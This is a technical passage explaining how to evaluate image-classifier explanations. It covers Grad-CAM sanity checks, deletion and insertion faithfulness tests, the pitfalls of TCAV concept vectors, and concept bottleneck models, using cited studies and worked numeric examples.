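*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many of the others gave sensible-looking explanations for a handwritten zero even when the network had trained on random labels and could do no better than guess. Draelos and Carin list Grad-CAM among the methods that passed and guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method, among those that failed. Grad-CAM also passed more recently, in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). Ahmed and Syfullah randomised the head and final stage of a small convolutional network they had trained to recognise hand signs, and the Grad-CAM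 maps faded to an almost even field.

A faithful map must pass the check, but passing is far from enough to show that a map is faithful. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. In the network with location-dependent weights, random new grass weights would almost certainly have a different average, which would change the heat on the lower cells. Grad-CAM would therefore pass, even though half of its original heat was in the wrong place. A pass also doesn't rule out tampering, since people can manipulate heat maps by altering the image or the network.

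Failing the randomisation check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures that contained more than one object, with networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, now highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The result therefore depends on the images, and it can also depend on how one compares the maps, because some numerical measures distinguish maps that look nearly the same.

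### Two classes, one map

Even a map that depends on the weights may depend very little on the class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, drew separate maps for the two classes to which a network gave the highest scores for an image. They kept the hottest 5% of pixels in each map and measured the overlap. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half, which is a lenient standard.

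On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. With DenseNet-201, it passed at the last convolutional layer but failed at the normalisation layer before the pooling. A user who tried only one of these layers would have got the wrong general impression.

For ResNet-50, overlap between the maps for the two most likely classes is not necessarily an error. The network averages its last feature maps, so a Grad-CAM map computed from them correctly divides the positive evidence among the cells. The two classes are often similar, such as the blue grosbeak and the grandala, so faithful maps for them may coincide. Such a map does not show why the network chose one class over the other.

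Ahmed and Syfullah encountered this when they examined five misclassified hand signs. In every case, the maps for the correct sign and the predicted sign both highlighted the hand. They concluded that the network had found the hand but confused the signs. That is plausible, but the maps could not show which detail of the hand had caused the confusion.

CASE, proposed by Williamson and colleagues, removes the part of a class's gradient shared with the three classes most often confused with that class. It passed the overlap test on all four networks. However, the evidence that separates two classes can be a small part of the evidence that supports either, and the pixels CASE selected were not clearly more important to the prediction than those selected by other methods. Removing the hottest 5% of pixels lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6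 with Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, the pixels chosen by LayerCAM and Score-CAM mattered more than those chosen by CASE.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests use erasure to score a heat map. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels, hottest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and it lies between 0 and 1. A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. Removing or restoring pixels in random order provides a baseline.

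Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so they can miss the averaging error. In the example with location-dependent weights, Grad-CAM and the true map both rank the upper left cell first. Deleting that cell lowers the logit from 4 to 0 and restoring it returns the logit to 4, so the two maps receive the same scores. If the stripe activation were 1 instead of 4, Grad-CAM would rank the grass above the zebra, and the scores would reveal the error.

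Four studies from 2026 compared Grad-CAM with a random order on different kinds of images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used maps of defects on silicon wafers. Ahmed and Syfullah used their hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of healthy and diseased crops, mostly leaves, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used breast MRI scans. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

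| Images and network | Deleted pixels replaced by | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet18 with attention modules | zero | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Wafers, DenseNet121 | zero | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Hand signs, small convolutional network | blur | 0.081 | 0.211 |
| Crops, small convolutional network | blur | at least 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Breast MRI, vision transformer | black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
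| Breast MRI, vision transformer | nothing (attention masking) | 0.336 | 0.512 |

On the wafers, Grad-CAM was no better than chance. The ResNet18 maps had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner whatever the defect. Another method, RISE, did find decisive pixels, scoring 0.091 on the same network. RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and gives most heat to the pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. Jia and colleagues partly blame Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which cannot pick out a small defect in an image only 64 pixels wide.

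The hand signs gave the opposite result. Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order on deletion, and on insertion it scored 0.888 against the random order's 0.605. Grad-CAM++ drew tighter maps around the fingers but did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests. Ahmed and Syfullah think the network used the whole hand, so the tighter map left out some of the evidence.

On the crop photographs, the two tests contradicted each other. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both did worse than random on deletion but slightly better on insertion, scoring at least 0.925 against 0.902 for random. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so deleting one compact region leaves plenty of diseased texture elsewhere. Random deletion presumably damages the texture everywhere. They treat insertion as the more informative test for such images, which may be right, but they decided this after seeing that the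 maps did better on it.

A broader benchmark gives little reason to trust any single score. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks. They used two related measures of whether the heat on a set of pixels matches the change in output when those pixels change, rather than deletion and insertion scores. One of them, faithfulness correlation, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method and network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). This may reflect the measure more than the maps, since altering a few hundred pixels at a time may barely affect the output. On the other measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, one of the transformers.

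Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by how well they located the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of the older evidence for heat maps comes from convolutional networks, and it is a weak guide to how the same methods behave on transformers.

### What replaces the deleted pixels

A network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting one usually means replacing its value, and the replacement can itself disrupt the prediction. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM's order beat a random order by only 0.008 when the deleted patches were filled with black. This black was darker than anything in the test scans, and the network had probably never processed an input like it, so even randomly placed patches quickly lowered its confidence. The gap grew to 0.077 with white patches and to 0.153 with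 patches set to the darkest value in each scan.

The largest gap, 0.176, came from attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's attention calculations without replacing it. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled option, though it works only for transformers. HiResCAM, whose guarantee does not cover this network, did worse than Grad-CAM under all four rules. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the methods might rank differently on a stronger one.

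Changing the replacement can even reverse a ranking. On the wafers, Jia and colleagues first replaced deleted pixels with zero, the value of the empty background. Among the networks' usual explanation methods, attention rollout on a small vision transformer scored best, at 0.221. (Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the class token.) When they used blur instead, its score worsened to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 scored best, at 0.559. Blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which gives a map a worse score even if it marks the defect accurately.

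Patch size can matter in a similar way. Deleting scattered single pixels speckles the whole image but leaves large shapes visible, while deleting large squares removes whole parts and leaves the rest untouched. The speckles may disrupt a network more than the squares do if it relies on texture, and less if it relies on shape. The random baseline's score shifts along with the map's. Poolpol and colleagues list patch size among the choices that affect these tests, but they did not vary it.

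One alternative is to delete the hottest pixels from the training images and train a new network on what is left. Poolpol and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of this kind, by Hooker and colleagues, in which several methods scored close to random. Retraining lets the network adapt to the patches painted over the deleted pixels, but it measures what a new network can learn without those pixels, which is not quite the same as what the original network used.

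The choice of images affects the scores as much as the replacement rule does. When Jia and colleagues moved from wafers to photographs of manufactured objects, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 scored 0.413 and RISE, the clear winner on the wafers, scored 0.886. They trained each network only once for this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. The vision transformer's attention map overlapped best with the real defects, so an inspector would probably have preferred it, but its deletion score was poor, at 0.770. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of network, explanation method and replacement rule, and they want anyone who deploys heat maps to report the rule along with the score.

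## TCAV: testing whether a class depends on a concept chosen by the user

Even a faithful heat map doesn't show which property of the marked region mattered. With TCAV, the user chooses a property, supplies pictures of it, and gets a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the property raises a class's logit. This score is simple to compute, but it is much harder to establish that the direction tested in the network's activations represents only that property.

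### From example pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues start with a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. These form the probe set, which defines the concept and is separate from the classifier's training data. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and a small set can be enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier visualisations of a network's dumbbell class, which included the arm holding the dumbbell.

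The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images' activations.

The next step measures how fast the class's logit rises along that direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is then

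$$D(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is the gradient multiplied by the vector entry by entry and added up. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : D(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class's logit for almost every image of the class. A score near 0 means that the step almost never raises the logit, usually because it lowers the logit instead. A score around 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

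### One concept, two vectors, opposite answers

In the pooled zebra network, the TCAV score depends heavily on the concept vector. Suppose the "horse" class has a weight of −1 for stripes and 1 for grass (slightly different from before, to keep the numbers simple). A user who photographs striped objects against many different backgrounds might get the vector (1, 0), which has no grass component. The derivative is then −1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −1 for every horse photograph, so the TCAV score is 0, correctly indicating that stripes count against "horse".

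Another user takes the striped pictures from a safari album, where stripes usually appear with grass. The activations of these pictures average (0.8, 1.0), and those of the random images average (0.2, 0.2). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), and the best linear classifier gives the same vector if both groups scatter equally in all directions. The derivative is now −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = +0.2 and the score is 1, so the result has reversed even though the vector is still labeled "striped".

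Both scores are extreme because the head is linear. The gradient is (−1, 1) for every photograph, so all the horse images have the same derivative along the concept direction and the score can only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) avoids TCAV at such layers for this reason. If nonlinear layers follow the chosen one, seven out of ten horse photographs might have a positive derivative, for a score of 0.7.

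The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because it uses only the sign of each derivative. A derivative of 0.2 counts as much as one of 20, so a concept with a score of 1 may matter far less to the class than one with a score of 0.8. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

### Repeated runs and the test against 0.5

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, with the significance threshold halved to correct for multiple tests. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" had scored high for zebras at one layer. Those vectors failed the test, and "striped" always ranked first among the ones that passed.

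Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another. The average score of these random CAVs is often close to 0.5 but need not equal it.

A concept can pass the test with an average score only slightly above 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, the standard error is about 0.009, so an average score of 0.53 would be highly significant even though the concept fails to raise the logit for 47% of the images. Irrelevant concepts can also pass by chance, and someone who tries 100 of them at a threshold of 1% should expect about one to pass.

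A more serious problem, which Nicolson and colleagues note, is that the concept images usually stay the same in every run and only the random images change. If the stripe images were safari photos, the vector would partly encode grass in every run. The test would then give strong but misleading support for the claim that stripes make a horse more likely, because the effect could come from the grass.

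### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote a caption into each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The noise level was the probability that a picture got a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. With no noise, the caption always matched the class, so a network could classify the picture from the word alone. They trained four networks at different noise levels and then tested them on pictures without captions. The more a network had relied on the captions, the less accurate it should be on this test.

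The TCAV experiment used one vector made from pictures of the class and another made from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. All four networks had relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score also rose. This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different cues, but the experiment did not test it on concepts that are hard to tell apart.

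The results were less clear for a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, however, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high score even though doctors associate it with level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, possibly because of this sign. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to reduce the sign's importance to the model at level 1.

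That explanation fits, but the score does not prove it. The aneurysm vector could also reflect the proper signs of level 1 if the two often appear together or if the network represents them similarly.

### A different vector in every layer

TCAV works at one layer at a time, and the choice of layer can change the result. Nicolson and colleagues define two vectors as consistent if adding the first at an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second at a later one. With $f$ for the part of the network between the layers, this requires

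$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$. A single ReLU is enough to break the rule. Suppose the first vector lowers a channel by 3. If the channel's value was 4, the output falls by 3, but if it was 1, the output falls only by 1, because it stops at zero. No fixed vector in the later layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency is possible only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$, which would be a strange thing for a trained network to learn.

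TCAV's results can depend on which layer is tested. Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, lets researchers examine this by controlling the concepts that define each class. In one network, results from one layer indicated that crosses raised a class's logit, while results from the next indicated that they lowered it. The linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both layers, so poor detection did not explain the disagreement. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the "tiger" and "leopard" logits in a late layer, but the test found no sensitivity to stripes in earlier layers.

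Outright contradictions between layers are fairly rare. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers on the direction of the effect from 0, for an even split, to 1, for full agreement. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. However, 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results scored 0.5 or lower, where 0.5 is the score for a split of three layers to one.

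Making CAVs in several layers reveals disagreement between layers but doesn't resolve it, since different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. Late layers are usually the better place to start because they are closer to the logit and linear classifiers tend to detect concepts more accurately there.

### Concepts that come together

A CAV is entangled if it also responds to a concept other than its labelled one. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately caused this by training a network on a version of the Elements dataset in which only triangles could be red. They then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The concept "red" still got a high TCAV score because its vector had become similar to the vector for "triangle". The two vectors were not similar with the unaltered dataset.

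They consider it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that the network did not need red, though it doesn't quite rule out that red helped. Every red shape in this dataset was a triangle, so the network could have used colour as extra evidence without making mistakes.

Mutually exclusive concepts can also become entangled. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. The vector for "red" therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green".

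The suggested check is to compute the cosine similarity between all pairs of CAVs and look for surprising values. The similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. This check can reveal entanglement but not remove it. As a partial remedy for related concepts, Kim and colleagues train a relative CAV to separate, say, striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random images. The vector then captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures. This would not solve the problem with the safari album unless the dotted and meshed pictures contained as much grass as the striped ones.

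An entangled result can look convincing. For example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and made CAVs for clinical signs that experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. With random images as the negative set, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they used images labelled "absent" instead. Many TCAV scores then agreed across layers, and the irregular signs raised the logit for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

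The cosine similarities did not look sensible. The vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the vector for irregular ones, although the two should be opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both vectors had the same negative set. If so, each may have represented little more than the presence of vascular structures. They concluded that nobody should interpret these TCAV scores, however plausible they look.

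### Concepts tied to a position

Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer, so a CAV has a separate entry for each channel in each cell. If every concept image has its stripes on the left, the vector may have large entries for the left-hand cells and almost none for the right. The score would then measure how the class depends on stripes on the left, even if the concept is labelled only "striped".

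Nicolson and colleagues show this by reshaping the vector into a grid and computing its length in each cell. Cells where the length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the derivative. When they restricted the concept to one part of the probe images, the larger lengths were confined to the corresponding part of the grid.

This property can help TCAV detect when a network treats the same concept differently in different places. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high score, while the vector for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

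If the user wants a vector for stripes anywhere in the image, the concept images should show them in many positions. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders was strong mainly along the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images improved the accuracy of the linear classifiers and gave significant results in more layers, but the vector remained lopsided.

### The choice of pictures

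The safari album is an extreme case, but ordinary datasets cause a similar problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) took a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and hockey arenas, and made CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two common sources of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, yet the cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged only about 0.08. Among five randomly chosen concepts, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

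Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets explain the low similarity. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The low similarity makes it hard to regard either vector as the network's representation of a rock. It does not prove that the TCAV scores would differ, because two very different directions can both raise the same logit.

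Other concept methods had the same weakness. A simple linear model explained the "hockey arena" class through grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but through playthings and roads with Pascal. A method that labels individual channels gave very different labels with the two datasets for 60 of the 123 channels it examined. For example, it labelled one channel "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

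Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the classifier's training data. They admit this is difficult, since few large datasets have concept labels. A user can collect new pictures for a handful of concepts but would struggle to do so for hundreds.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bedroom" through "bed" makes most sense if the network recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to recognise than the classes they are used to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations and measured normalised average precision, which is higher when the right images are ranked first and is adjusted for how common those images are. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5%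 for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

The same pattern held for individual classes. One concept method explained "bathroom" mainly through toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. The network scored 43.3% for bathrooms, while the scores for the concepts ranged from 9.6% for screen doors to 39.9% for toilets.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a whole network had learned the classes, while the concept classifiers were single linear layers on another network's activations. This matters less for TCAV, because a CAV comes from the same kind of linear layer. If that layer cannot detect screen doors, its vector is a poor basis for testing whether screen doors matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but add that this does not guarantee a correct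 explanation.

They also studied how many concepts people can handle, using 125 online participants. Each participant ticked the concepts visible in a photograph and used an explanation, written as a weighted sum of concepts, to guess which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Share of visible concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the model's output | Median time per image |
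|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| 10 example images, no concepts | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Participants took longer and made more oversights when explanations had more concepts, and none of the concept explanations did much better than showing examples. When choosing between explanation lengths, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend staying below 32. That limit is based mostly on preference, since recognition had already fallen sharply at 16. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. TCAV gives one score per concept, so the limit applies to how many scores a report should present together.

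### Separating the concept from the noise

A linear classifier finds a direction that separates two groups, which may not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose adding stripes to a picture changes the zebra network's activations by (1, 0), while brighter pictures raise the stripe and grass channels equally. Brightness then makes stripes harder to detect from the stripe channel alone. The classifier can cancel out brightness by subtracting the grass channel from the stripe channel, which gives the vector (0.71, −0.71). This vector detects stripes very well, but it points partly away from grass, even though adding stripes doesn't change the grass channel.

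A "meadow" class with weights (0, 1) does not depend on stripes. But the derivative along the classifier's vector is −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0, and stripes seem to count against meadows.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the classifier with a regression in the opposite direction. An ordinary CAV predicts the concept label from the activation. Their pattern-based CAV predicts the activation from the label:

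$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $a$ is the activation, $t$ the concept label and $\sigma_t^2$ the label's variance. When an image either has the concept or lacks it, this is simply the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, up to a constant factor. In the brightness example, the averages differ by (1, 0), and the derivative for "meadow" is 0. FastCAV, a variant designed for speed, gives the same direction.

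Pahde and colleagues compared both kinds of vector with the true direction, which they found by adding a concept to an image or removing it and recording how the activation changed. The pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and three datasets. The ordinary vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what they are trained to do.

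The effect on TCAV was visible in a set of artificial birds where one body part defined each class and the others were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while ordinary vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet18, every type of vector reached the maximum distance. That result may not be informative, because any vector will score 0 or 1 if only pooling and a linear head follow the chosen layer. Measuring distance from 0.5 also treats 0 and 1 as equally good, although only 1 would have the right sign.

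In a second test, Pahde and colleagues used the vectors to repair networks. They added timestamps to some melanoma images so that the networks learned to rely on the timestamps, then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the pattern-based vector reduced the share of the evidence that a separate explanation method assigned to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while ordinary vectors reduced it only to between 54% and 60%. In the two other networks, no vector lowered the share by more than 3 percentage points.

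Ordinary CAVs remain the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present, for instance in bottlenecks built from CAVs. Pattern-based vectors also don't solve the problem with the safari album. The difference between the album's averages is exactly (0.6, 0.8), because grass accompanies stripes throughout the probe set and therefore isn't treated as noise.

### When the count turns on a coin flip

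The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, which makes it unstable for neutral concepts. Their derivatives are close to zero, so small differences in the random images can change the signs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that collecting more images may not fix this. The concept vector becomes more stable as the probe set grows, with a variance that falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N images. But if the true derivative for an image is zero, its estimate is still as likely to be positive as negative, however small it becomes, so the image's 0-or-1 count keeps a variance of 1/4.

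The usual response is to split the probe images into several batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores. This makes the result more stable, but each CAV is noisier because it is trained on fewer images.

Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on all the images and replace the hard count with a smooth function. In the form they recommend, an image contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{D(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

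where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of the derivative due to the uncertain CAV and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The class's score is the average over its images. With $\kappa = 1$, each contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive, provided that the errors are normal and that positive and negative values were equally likely beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as averaging over $s$ batches, with no more variance. A very large $\kappa$ brings back the ordinary count.

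The table works this out for a single image, with the last column corresponding to five batches.

| Derivative | Standard deviation | Ordinary count | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| −0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The measurements in the last two rows are almost the same, but the ordinary count gives opposite results. The smooth score still does not measure the size of an effect. With enough probe images, the standard deviation becomes tiny, so even a trivial positive derivative gives a value close to 1.

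Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on ten attributes and ten species of birds, and redrew the probe images 250 times for each setting. The ordinary score varied most and the version matched to batch averaging varied least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing adds little for someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

The same tests also showed that smoothing cannot separate an attribute from the species in which it is common. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector that separates birds with the attribute from all other birds partly separates species. Using a balanced vector, built from comparisons within each species, could considerably change the share of images with a positive derivative. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to this balanced vector grew slightly as the probe set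 grew, because the extra images gave a more precise estimate of a direction that mixed the attribute with species.

### Sensitivity, use and null results

Even a perfect CAV gives only the gradient of the class score along the concept direction, which doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the score. The derivative for grass would therefore be positive even for the zebra on sand, where there is no grass. Pahde and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing the TCAV score only over images that contain the concept.

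A class can also depend heavily on a concept and show no sensitivity to it. Suppose the zebra logit is 2 × min(stripe, 1), so it stops rising once the stripe channel reaches 1. In a photograph with a stripe value of 1.5, removing the stripes would lower the logit from 2 to 0, but increasing the stripe value slightly would not change it, so the derivative is zero. If every zebra photograph had a stripe value above 1, the TCAV score would be 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the logit.

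A better way to find out whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept in the image and observe the prediction. Kim and colleagues did this by removing the captions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce images with and without a concept. That takes more work than computing a CAV, and the generator may change other things in the image too.

A null result, a score that does not differ significantly from 0.5 or from the scores of random vectors, is weak evidence that a concept is irrelevant. The concept may raise the logit in half the images and lower it in the other half. The linear classifier may also have failed to find the concept, since TCAV works only where activations with and without it are well separated. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that they may not be in shallow networks, for example. The classifier's accuracy on new images helps to distinguish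 these cases. If accuracy is close to chance, the score does not measure sensitivity to the concept. If it is high, the class may be insensitive to the concept at that layer, but another layer may give a different result.

Even when concept vectors are accurate, TCAV can give conflicting results at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a ruler in a photo affected the melanoma network's prediction. At one late layer, the test indicated that rulers made "malignant" more likely, and at another, less likely. The two vectors' accuracies differed by less than 1 percentage point. The researchers had no reason to trust one layer over the other, so they drew no conclusion about rulers.

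## Concept bottleneck models: classifiers that decide through named concepts

TCAV's results can depend on which layer is tested, because nothing in an ordinary network ties a concept to one layer or direction. A concept bottleneck model removes this ambiguity by computing one number for each concept and predicting the class from those numbers alone.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

A bottleneck model computes $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where the concept encoder $g$ computes concept scores from an image $x$ and the head $f$ predicts the class from those scores. Koh and colleagues build one from an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept's label. Training this way requires concept labels $c$ and a class label $y$ for every training image, but the trained model needs no labels for new images.

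Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Let $L_Y$ be the loss for the class, $L_C$ the loss for all the concepts together, and $i$ the number of the training image. Independent training fits each part to the true labels separately:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big).$$

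Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, but then trains the head on the encoder's scores instead of the true concept labels:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once, with a factor $\lambda$ that sets how much the concepts count:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

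Suppose the encoder tends to give zebras in the shade a score of only 0.2 for "striped". A head trained independently has learned from labels of 0 and 1, so it doesn't correct for these low scores. With sequential training, the head can learn to compensate, for example with a larger weight. Joint training can also change the score itself to improve classification, even if the score then matches the concept less well.

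As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for one of their tasks and 1 for the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and states that its results depend heavily on them.

### Correcting a concept by hand

A zebra classifier with two concepts, "striped" and "four-legged", might compute a single logit $S = 3 \times \text{striped} + \text{four-legged} - 2.5$. The probability of "zebra" is then $1/(1+e^{-S})$. For an image of a zebra in the shade, the encoder gives 0.2 for "striped" and 0.9 for "four-legged". The logit is 0.6 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.0 and the probability is 0.27, so the model does not label the image a zebra.

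A user who can see the stripes sets "striped" to 1. The head recomputes the logit as 3 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.80 without any retraining. Correcting "four-legged" from 0.9 to 1 instead would have raised the logit only to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, so it matters a great deal which concept the user checks first.

An intervention of this kind changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score may improve its estimate of the arthritis, but reducing the swelling wouldn't necessarily improve the patient's joint.

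Correcting a concept is less straightforward when the head takes concept logits instead of probabilities, as in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird classifiers, because a label of 1 does not correspond to any particular logit. So they set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. A joint model whose head took probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error rate without them was higher (22.4% against 19.9%).

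### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design in 2020 on two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model grades for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The table compares the bottlenecks with a standard network trained without the concepts. The knee column gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade.

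| Training | Bird species, error rate | Knee grade, root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

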